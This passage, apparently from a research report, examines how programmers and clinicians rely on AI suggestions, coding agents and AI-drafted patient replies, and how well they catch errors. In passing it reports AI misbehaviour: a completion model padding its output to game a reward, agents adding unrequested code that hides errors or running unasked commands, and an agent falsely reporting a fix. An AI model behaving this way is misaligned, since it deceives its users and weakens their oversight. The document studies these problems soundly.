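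GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimizes for "accepted and retained characters", which gives more weight to longer suggestions and none to text that users soon delete. GitHub reports that a new model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and acceptance rate by 12%. These are relative gains, and GitHub doesn't give the underlying levels or say how long a character must stay in the code to count as retained.

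A measure based on characters rewards longer completions. GitHub reports that an early version of the model, rewarded in training for useful suggestions, produced overly long completions padded with comments, and the company had to add penalties to stop this.

Acceptance rate is still in use. GitHub's documentation for business customers lists it among the figures on their dashboard. In GitHub's exported data, clicking the Copy button on a block of code counts as an acceptance, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not.

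### When it pays to accept a flawed suggestion

An experimenter who scored Fiona's decision when she pressed Tab would count it as overreliance, because the line contained a mistake. But she fixed the mistake with one keystroke, whereas typing the whole line would have taken about 60. Accept-and-repair, or taking a partly correct output and then fixing it, makes sense when the repair takes less work than starting from nothing.

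With invented times, suppose a longer function takes 12 minutes to write by hand, and a suggested version takes 2 minutes to read.

| What the programmer does | Reading | Repairing or writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion and writes by hand | 0 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| Reads it, rejects it and writes by hand | 2 min | 12 min | 14 min |
| Accepts it and repairs a simple fault | 2 min | 3 min | 5 min |
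| Accepts it and repairs a deep fault | 2 min | 16 min | 18 min |

Once she has read the suggestion, those 2 minutes are gone whatever she does, so she should repair it if that will take less than 12 minutes. Whether to read it at all depends on how often suggestions are easy to repair. Let *p* be the share that need only the 3-minute repair, and suppose she rejects the rest after reading them. Her average time is then:

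2 + 3*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 14 − 9*p* minutes

This is less than 12 minutes if *p* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. She can therefore save time by reading suggestions even if she rejects most of them, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a tool is useless.

The calculation assumes that she can recognize a deep fault by reading. If she can't, she may discover it only after 10 minutes of repairs. If she misses it altogether, then until the program fails, the suggestion will seem to have taken only the time she spent reading it.

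*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of repairable code written by Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot. One function was supposed to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Its overall logic was right, but it had the wrong name and used a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. Another, which converted numbers to base 7, added an unwanted `0` to every result. A programmer could fix either function and keep most of its code.

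Repair does not always save time in practice. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which 95 programmers wrote a web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. They also cite a 24-person experiment in which Copilot made no significant difference to completion time, although participants clearly preferred to have it.

### Highlighting the code most likely to need an edit

Repair is cheaper if the programmer knows where to look. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two ways of marking suspicious code. They gave 30 programmers three tasks, each with a Codex completion that contained errors, and each programmer worked once under each of three conditions:

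- The code had no highlights.
- Highlights marked tokens, which are words or parts of words, that Codex had given a low probability when it generated them.
- Highlights marked tokens that at least four out of six other programmers had changed when they corrected the same code.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
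| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of all suggested tokens kept | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of highlighted tokens kept | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights based on other people's edits than with highlights based on probability. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

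Low probability is a poor guide to errors because a model can be unsure for harmless reasons. Many names would work for a new variable, so each gets a low probability. The model can also be confident and wrong. In the base 7 function, the probability highlights marked correct words such as `if` and `return`, while the highlights based on edits marked only the unwanted `0`.

The share of all tokens that programmers kept did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But with highlights based on edits, programmers made far more of their changes where other programmers had needed to make them. A survival rate for the whole suggestion would not have shown this difference.

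These highlights were a best case, like the ones Sarti and colleagues took from other translators' edits, because a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Even with these highlights, deleting the highlighted `0` made the function pass every test, but it still failed in one situation that the tests didn't cover.

Later tools try to mark the choices that matter most to the programmer. *Spotlight*, described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), flags parts of AI-written changes for a reviewer and ranks them by severity. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool of this kind with 18 programmers. The tool highlights a token if the model was uncertain and a second model judges that an alternative would significantly change how the program behaves. The programmer can open a list of alternatives with short explanations.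 For a line that scrambles passwords before storing them, for example, the list includes more secure methods.

Each participant did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool. Their code averaged 2.7 security vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.9 without it, a reduction of 31%. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to produce insecure code, so the numbers don't show how common such vulnerabilities are in everyday work. The experiment also can't separate the effects of HiLDe's highlights, alternatives and explanations, because the tool combines them.

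Participants took about twice as long to accept suggestions from HiLDe as from the ordinary tool, which Anaya González and colleagues interpret as more critical thinking. Some of that time must have gone into reading the alternatives, and time before acceptance is a weak sign of scrutiny. The lower number of vulnerabilities with HiLDe is better evidence. Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with either tool, and their code passed all the supplied tests in 70 of 72 cases. Every password solution written with the ordinary tool was insecure, so code that passed its tests could still need repair.

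## Coding agents: how much of their work is kept, and how much is checked

A code completion tool suggests a few lines at a time, while a coding agent makes a whole change from a request in ordinary language. It reads the program's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and reports what it has done. Suppose George asks an agent to let customers of a web shop cancel their orders. The agent proposes a plan, asks permission to run some commands, and hands him changes to five files. George can judge the plan, the commands and the finished feature, but unlike Fiona, he does not get one line at a time to accept with a keypress.

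Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how users and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, divide decisions. A model read about 400,000 sessions and listed the decisions in each. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. An acceptance rate for single suggestions is of little use here, so researchers instead measure how much of the agent's code people keep and how often they step in.

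### Code that reaches a commit

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from 707 public software projects for *SWE-chat*, to find out how much of the agents' work developers keep. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. The logs show whether each committed line came from the agent or a person. All of these developers chose to publish their logs, so they are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project, and the data include no private company code.

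Baumann and colleagues calculate two rates, which are easy to confuse:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines left after its own rewrites

Suppose George's agent writes 100 lines in total but replaces 10 of them before it finishes, leaving 90. George deletes 30 and commits 60. The coding efficiency is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, and the survival rate is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. The real figures were close to these, with a coding efficiency of 59.4% and a survival rate of 65.4%. Most of the loss was code that developers deleted before committing, which made up 29.8% of everything the agents wrote.

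The survival rate leaves out lines that the agent itself replaced, which makes it a better measure of George's reliance when he had no chance to judge those lines. But Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has complained and asked for a new version. In those cases the user rejected the first attempt, and only the coding efficiency reflects that.

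Both rates are probably too high, because the tool saves no log when a developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The line-by-line comparison can also lower the rates by counting moved or rewritten code as deleted. This effect seems small, because 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand did not reappear in the commit in any form.

In the first data release, in April 2026, coding efficiency was only 44.3%. By September, the number of projects had grown from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code had fallen from 85% to 69%. The two figures therefore describe different groups of people using a different mix of agents, though the agents may also have improved.

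### Better code or less scrutiny

The researchers sort sessions into three modes, according to how much of the committed code the agent wrote. In human-only sessions, people use the agent for other work, such as explaining existing code. "Vibe coding", a popular name for leaving the programming to an AI, here means that the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

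| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Coding efficiency | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Survival rate | – | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Developers kept more of the agent's code when they were vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues say this is hard to interpret, because the agent's output may have suited the request better, or "it may reflect lower user scrutiny". Edit distance in translation is ambiguous in the same way.

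How the modes are defined may also produce part of the gap. Suppose an agent writes 90 lines for George. If he commits them unchanged, the session counts as vibe coding. If he replaces 30 of them with his own, the agent wrote 60 of the 90 committed lines, and the session counts as collaborative. Sessions in which people replace a lot of the agent's work therefore tend to count as collaborative, which lowers that mode's retention.

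The security findings are some evidence that developers kept more vibe-coded code because they checked it less, rather than because it was better. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, which is 3.8 times the human-only rate and 3.2 times the collaborative rate. But people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of programs, and a developer can read every line carefully and still not recognize a security hole. A finding also isn't proof that an attacker could exploit the code.

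People who let the agent write everything still pushed back often. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts, whatever the mode. They also interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, a turn being the agent's work between one user prompt and the next. One user had asked for an update to a documentation file and stopped the agent when it began running installation commands. In total, users pushed back or interrupted in about half of all turns. A language model classified the pushback, so the exact share is uncertain.

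Frequent pushback can coexist with frequent security findings because people can find many faults without reading the code. In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. George can test the cancel button in the same way, but he can't learn from clicking it whether a stranger could cancel someone else's order.

Vibe coding was less efficient than collaborative coding, even though developers kept a larger share of the agent's code. Each committed line cost about three times as much, and 100 committed lines took a median of 10.7 minutes instead of 5.5. These times exclude any programming that people did before or after the session.

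### Extra lines and unneeded code

Agents often add things that nobody asked for, so a developer may delete agent code that isn't faulty. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu measured how much of what agents add is unnecessary. They took 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models to tasks from two standard sets of test problems. They split each solution into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test then failed, the block was necessary. They graded solutions by human developers in the same way.

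On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but only 21% of the extra edits were code. Another 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were necessary, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code, though about the same share of agents' and developers' code was necessary.

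The agents' slight advantage over developers depends on which check is used. Tests miss some of what a program should do, so Goel and colleagues also compared how the code behaved with and without a given block of code, using inputs that the tests did not cover. Under this stricter check, agents fell 4.5 percentage points behind developers instead of being 2.3 points ahead, though the check may favor developers because it uses their solution as the reference. Under both checks, most of the agents' code was necessary, so a solution twice as long as a person's does not mean that half of it is waste.

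The remaining 11% still matters to a reviewer. When the researchers probed the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error it would otherwise have reported. If George commits everything, he keeps blocks like these and his survival rate is 100%. If he deletes three redundant tests, his survival rate falls even though he found nothing wrong.

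Developers can't rely on coding agents to remove the unneeded code they add. In one study, agents asked to review their own changes found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

### Code that stays after merging

Others often get to check code after George commits it. In many projects, a developer or an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main version of the program. Several research groups have studied how long agents' code then lasts compared with people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes their conflicting findings. One group found that code written by people lasts longer than code from any agent it studied, another that people replace both at a similar rate, and a third that the difference depends on the agent.

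To see whether such differences come from the agents or from the measuring, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analyzed the same merged code in many ways. They had 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, and followed each line for at least five months. They varied nine choices, each of which a careful researcher could defend:

| Choice | Options they compared |
|---|---|
| Following a line | By its line number, or by its identity as it moves |
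| Files | With or without copied and machine-generated code |
| Unit | Lines, blocks of lines, or whole pull requests |
| Modification | Any edit, or only edits that change the code's structure |
| Reason for a modification | Judged by keywords or by language models |
| Comparison | Across all projects, or only within the same project |
| Uncertainty | Lines treated as independent, or grouped by project |
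| Follow-up | Shorter or longer |
| Who made the modification | The author alone, or also credited co-authors |

They combined the choices about tracking, files, units, modifications and comparison into 88 analyses, 44 for each of two groups of agents. The first group is GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which developers supervise to varying degrees. The second is Devin alone, which its maker describes as an autonomous engineer that can take on whole tasks.

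Each analysis produces a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people or agents change two kinds of code. Suppose that on a given day they change 1 in every 1,000 previously unchanged human-written lines. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they change 0.8 in every 1,000 such agent-written lines that day, so the agent's code lasts longer. A ratio of 1.5 means that they change 1.5 in every 1,000, so the agent's code doesn't last as long. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

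The ratio is an average over the whole period, so it can obscure changes within it. Thirty days after merging, 90.4% of human lines were still unmodified, slightly more than the 88.8% and 88.2% for the two groups of agents. After about two months, the order reversed.

For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but mostly not its direction. Their code tended to last longer than human code, although many individual analyses were also consistent with no difference. The only analyses that found it lasted less time were some that counted blocks of lines and tracked them by line number. These are weak evidence, because inserting a line at the top of a file renumbers every line below it, and a program that looks only at numbers can mistake this for a change. In a manual check of 300 lines, only 36% of the modifications recorded by line number were real, compared with 99%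 of those recorded by identity.

The result for Devin depended on how Rahman and colleagues estimated uncertainty. When they treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that Devin's lines lasted a shorter time. Only 3 did when they grouped the lines by project, which is no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. None of the analyses within projects found a difference.

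Grouping matters so much because one decision can change many lines. If a developer rewrites a 500-line file in one commit, a program records 500 modifications, but they all reflect the same decision. In one analysis, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.896, meaning that its lines were changed at about 90% of the rate of human-written lines. Treating the lines as independent gives a confidence interval from 0.882 to 0.910, which would clearly show that Devin's code lasts longer. Grouping them by project gives 0.425 to 1.889, so people might be changing Devin's lines less than half as fast as human-written lines or almost twice as fast. Only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so the comparison within projects could easily miss a real difference.

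Rahman and colleagues applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and each result changed when they changed a single choice. So two research groups may disagree about an agent only because they counted differently.

Even a well-measured hazard ratio can't show whether anyone was right to merge the code. A line may last because it is good, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because people are afraid to change it. People also change good code when they add features. The human code used for comparison may also include AI-written work, since 5.5% of a sample of supposedly human pull requests showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description.

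### Approving everything and interrupting more

Retention rates don't measure how closely people watched the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this through the controls people use. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

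Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that users learn to monitor the agent as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step in advance and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a supervisor can be in control without approving every command. Anthropic also mentions other explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

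The less favorable reading is that people become complacent and check less as they get used to the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps run without intervening. That figure alone doesn't show neglect. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted it during one, so interruptions are only a small part of the supervision. Users also have no reason to interrupt a turn in which the agent does nothing wrong.

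The rise from 5% to 9% is consistent with both interpretations because the rate doesn't measure how many errors there were to catch. In this invented example, every interruption stops an error.

| | Turns with an error | Turns interrupted | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, easy tasks | 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 50% |
| Experienced user, easy tasks | 10 in 100 | 9 in 100 | 90% |
| Experienced user, hard tasks | 30 in 100 | 9 in 100 | 30% |

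The second user has become a better supervisor than the beginner, and the third a worse one, but their interruption rates are the same. Real interruptions also happen for a wider range of reasons. Claude classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had enough help to continue alone.

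People who approve each step in advance may not check much either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people check.

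The company therefore ran an experiment in which the correct response was known. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer whose own work was at risk. The decline also happened within single sessions, so it shows fatigue over hours, not how months of experience affect attention. Anthropic also published the results to justify showing fewer prompts. Still, the results make it doubtful that a beginner who clicks "approve" all day is checking more than an expert who has turned the prompts off.

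Users look harder at plans than at permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and only 3% of the permission requests. Similarly, in Baumann and colleagues' logs, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agent's actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A plan is short and concerns what the user wants, which George can judge better than the effect of an unfamiliar command. But a sensible plan can still lead to insecure code.

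To distinguish monitoring from complacency, researchers could follow the same developers over several months, with their consent, and plant known errors in the agent's work on comparable tasks in their own projects. Developers who have learned to monitor the agent should stop at least as many of these errors after they turn on automatic approval as before, while more should reach the commits of those who have become complacent. Researchers could also record whether developers open the changed files and how soon after an error they interrupt the agent.

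Instead of planting errors, researchers could link each session's approval settings to later bug fixes and security findings, and compare similar tasks. Anthropic has the settings but says it cannot see whether people later use or discard the code. SWE-chat already links sessions to commits, though only for developers who agreed to publish their logs.

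## AI drafts of patient messages and clinical notes

Clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) now sign AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website or app. They also sign visit notes that software drafts from a recording of the conversation. In both cases the clinician checks the draft and takes responsibility for it, as George does with his agent's code, but can't test it by running it. Researchers can compare a drafted note with what people said during the visit, but they have no such record for checking a reply.

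### Start with the draft, or start blank

Suppose Hannah, a family doctor, opens a message from a patient named Ivan. His new blood pressure tablets make him dizzy, and he asks whether he can stop taking them. Next to his message she sees a draft reply and two buttons, "Start with Draft", which opens the draft for editing, and "Start Blank Reply".

Most of the hospitals that have tried AI-drafted replies to patient messages did so in Epic's record software, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the drafting worked at Stanford. One model sorted each message into a category (general, results, medications or paperwork). GPT-4 then wrote a draft from the message, some data from the patient's record and the last clinic note.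 The study followed 162 clinicians for five weeks and compared their working times with those from an earlier five-week period.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test at UC San Diego. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, while 70 other physicians worked without drafts throughout. Two later studies had no random assignment. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the software logs of 75 health professionals in New York.

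| Study | Replies started from the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | 20% | No significant change |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, San Diego | – | Reading 21.8% longer, no significant change in replying |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen | 58% | No significant difference in total between blank replies and those that kept at least a tenth of the draft |
| Mandal and colleagues, New York | 19.4% | 6.8% shorter than for replies written from scratch |

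The San Diego result is the most reliable of these because it compares physicians who had access to drafts, whether or not they used them, with physicians who did not have access. Before the drafts arrived, the volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8%, or about 6 seconds. Reply time fell by about 4 seconds, but that could be chance. Their replies became 17.9% longer.

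NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians in New York took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they used an AI draft and 355 seconds when they didn't. The time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset this saving. Clinicians also chose which messages to answer from a draft, and if they chose the simpler ones, those replies would have been quicker anyway.

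Clinicians at Stanford reported feeling less burdened and less exhausted by work, even though they saved no time. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a 4-point scale. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Drafts might make replies easier to start even if they don't save time. Clinicians who liked the tool may also have been more likely to fill in the second survey.

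### What counts as using a draft

The 20% at Stanford is the average of 162 clinicians' individual rates. On average, a clinician had a draft available for 59.4 replies and started from 8.6 of those drafts, so clinicians used only about 14% of all available drafts. The two figures differ because clinicians who wrote few replies tended to use a larger share of their drafts, and averaging individual rates gives every clinician equal weight.

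A click also doesn't show that the clinician kept any of the text. In Groningen, clinicians clicked to start from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of these they kept less than a tenth of it by the researchers' measure. They kept a tenth or more in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think some clinicians clicked the wrong button.

Even that quarter depends on how one measures overlap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used two scores that run from 0 to 1 and compare texts word by word. BLEU-1 emphasizes precision (how many of the words in one text match the other), and ROUGE-1 emphasizes recall (how many of the other text's words it covers). They used BLEU-1 to decide which replies had discarded the draft. For the 302 replies in that group, the median BLEU-1 score was 0.01, but the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.58, so by ROUGE-1 many of them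 would appear to draw heavily on the draft. For replies that clinicians started from a blank page, the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.16, which gives a rough idea of how many words a draft and an independent reply share anyway.

They also report that "words adjusted" was 18% for the replies that kept a substantial part of the draft. The name is misleading because the figure compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply. If Hannah replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 different words, the figure would be 0%.

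Clinicians rarely send AI drafts unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits.

### Why low use isn't by itself underreliance

Clinicians who ignore four out of five AI drafts are relying too little on them only if the ignored drafts were worth using, and click data don't show whether they were.

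Some messages need no reply. In New York, the system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Other messages need only a short reply. In Groningen, replies that clinicians started from a blank message had a median length of 34 words and took 88 seconds to write. A draft can't save Hannah much of that time if she first has to read it and check it against Ivan's record. She may also take only an idea from the draft, such as asking about fainting, and click "Start Blank Reply", which the log records as a rejection.

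There is some evidence that clinicians ignore drafts they could have used. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 16 primary care physicians, who didn't have to send the replies, judged about the same share of AI drafts and human replies to be usable. In another study, physicians rated 74% of drafts as helpful after the developers had improved the model's instructions. These figures are much higher than the share of drafts that clinicians use at work. But checking a usable draft can still take longer than writing a reply, and the raters weren't under the time pressure of a clinic.

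Low use was probably in part a sensible response to poor drafts. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. Use also differs greatly between groups with the same software. At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care started from 44% of their drafts and nurses in the same clinics from 11%. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, although the model had the same instructions for both. The drafts may suit the questions that neurologists get, or neurologists may be less careful. Researchers could find out which by having both groups answer the same messages.

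They could also measure underreliance directly by giving clinicians a sample of the drafts they ignored and timing how long they take to fix each one. Hannah underrelied on a draft if she could have turned it into a good reply faster than she wrote her own.

### What clinicians keep and what they replace

Tai-Seale and colleagues print three drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One patient had a knee that was better and an elbow that hurt. The draft said it was good to hear about the knee and mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

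In another case, the draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a medicine. The physician kept the greeting, the good wishes for a trip to Thailand and most of the other pleasantries, but expressed concern about the dose and asked what the patient thought. An overlap score would suggest heavy reliance because the reply shares many words with the draft, even though the physician overruled the draft on the one decision that could have harmed the patient.

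Many edits tailor a draft rather than correct an error. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft themselves, or by telling the model what to change. Their edits mostly adapted generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. A sentence such as "your clinic will tell you when to come back" is true at any clinic, but the date is more useful to the patient. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing by hand, but it introduced errors. It also makes edit distance, already an ambiguous measure in translation, a weaker sign of effort, because a five-word instruction can rewrite a whole paragraph.

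### Replies that resemble the draft

Researchers can see how much an AI draft changes a reply by comparing replies written with and without one, as Green and colleagues did with translations.

 

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of answering invented patient messages. Six cancer specialists in Boston first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

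| | Average length |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own replies | 34 words |
| GPT-4's drafts | 169 words |
| Drafts after editing | 160 words |

Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. By this measure, the edited replies differed significantly from the physicians' own replies but not from the drafts. The drafts contained more education than the physicians' own replies, and more advice on self-care and on what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to describe what the physician would do next.

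The physicians also agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.10 for the unaided replies and 0.52 for the edited drafts. The researchers think more consistent answers may benefit patients, but they also suspect anchoring, in which physicians adopt the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

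The edited replies resembled the AI drafts partly because the physicians were instructed to make each draft clinically acceptable, which gave them no reason to delete harmless patient education that they would never have had time to write themselves. The missing advice to come in is more worrying, because a physician who would have written "please come in today" may not notice that a long, sensible draft leaves it out.

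The low agreement between unaided physicians also limits the popular method of grading AI drafts by comparing them with clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and report that AI answers often don't match what clinicians would say. Some of the mismatches must be faults in the drafts, but a second physician's reply might not have matched the first one's either.

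*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a poor draft can do damage. It adds to clinicians' workload if they correct it, and it reaches the patient uncorrected if they don't. An estimate of how much editing a draft needs predicts the added work, but whether the patient receives the uncorrected draft depends only on what the clinician does.

### Errors that reach the patient

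Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked the physicians in their study what would happen if a patient received GPT-4's draft unedited. The physicians saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it, and few got a medical fact wrong. These figures come from invented cases and a 2023 model, and they don't measure how often a clinician would send such a draft without correcting it.

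PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits fixed these problems.

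On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, or roughly 53 of the 80 they handled in total. Each of the four flawed drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so one unusually hard-to-see error doesn't explain the result. Only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

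A physician may edit a draft, for example by softening the greeting, and still miss an error in it. A hospital that monitors only the share of drafts its staff edit would count that reply as reviewed.

### What planted errors can prove

If Hannah leaves in a sentence that the experimenter knows is wrong, she either missed the error or failed to act on it. We can't conclude this from an edit rate alone. The simulation therefore shows that physicians can approve of AI drafts and still leave most of the serious errors in them uncorrected.

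It can't show how many flawed replies patients receive in practice. That number depends on three things:

flawed replies sent = drafts used × share of drafts with an error × share of those errors missed

Suppose clinicians use 1,000 drafts and miss two thirds of the errors. About 13 flawed replies go out if 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and about 133 if 20% do. Biro and colleagues set the share of drafts with errors themselves, at 4 in 18 (22%), much as Schemmer and colleagues fixed how often their AI was wrong.

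The last term may also depend on the middle one. A physician who finds an error in every fifth draft has good reason to keep looking, while one who hasn't seen an error for a month may have stopped. In that case, the real share of missed errors would be even higher than two thirds. On the other hand, Hannah knows her patients and might notice a wrong dose for Ivan that a physician in a simulation would accept for a stranger. She may also check drafts more carefully because her replies affect real patients' health.

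It is hard to say how common errors are in real drafts, because the answer depends on what counts as an error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a list of 59 types of error, from clinical mistakes to a lack of empathy. A physician who applied it to 100 drafts from Stanford found at least one error in 57. This overstates the usual rate, because the researchers deliberately drew half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged. The checker flagged 350 (22%) of 1,570 drafts that they had not selected in this way.

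The checker can't replace the physician, though. It assigned exactly the same error types as the physician in only 33% of the 100 messages. That rose to 50% when the researchers also gave it up to five earlier replies by the hospital's clinicians to similar messages. The improvement suggests that spotting some errors, such as a draft that sends a patient to the wrong department, requires knowing how the clinic works.

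Hospitals could avoid the artificial frequency of planted errors by looking for errors that occur naturally. Stanford's archive holds more than 146,000 patient messages, each with an AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. Physicians could mark the errors in a random sample of drafts and check which errors remained in the replies, as Sarti and colleagues' annotators did with translations. The physicians would still have to agree on what counts as an error.

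### A recording as a partial answer key

Agreement should be easier to reach for notes than for patient messages. Ambient scribes, software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note, have spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where over 7,000 physicians used them in more than 2.5 million visits within 14 months. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, so it can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up.

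Suppose Ivan comes in about his dizziness, and a scribe drafts the note. Hannah, or a researcher, can compare it with the recording.

| Draft note | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
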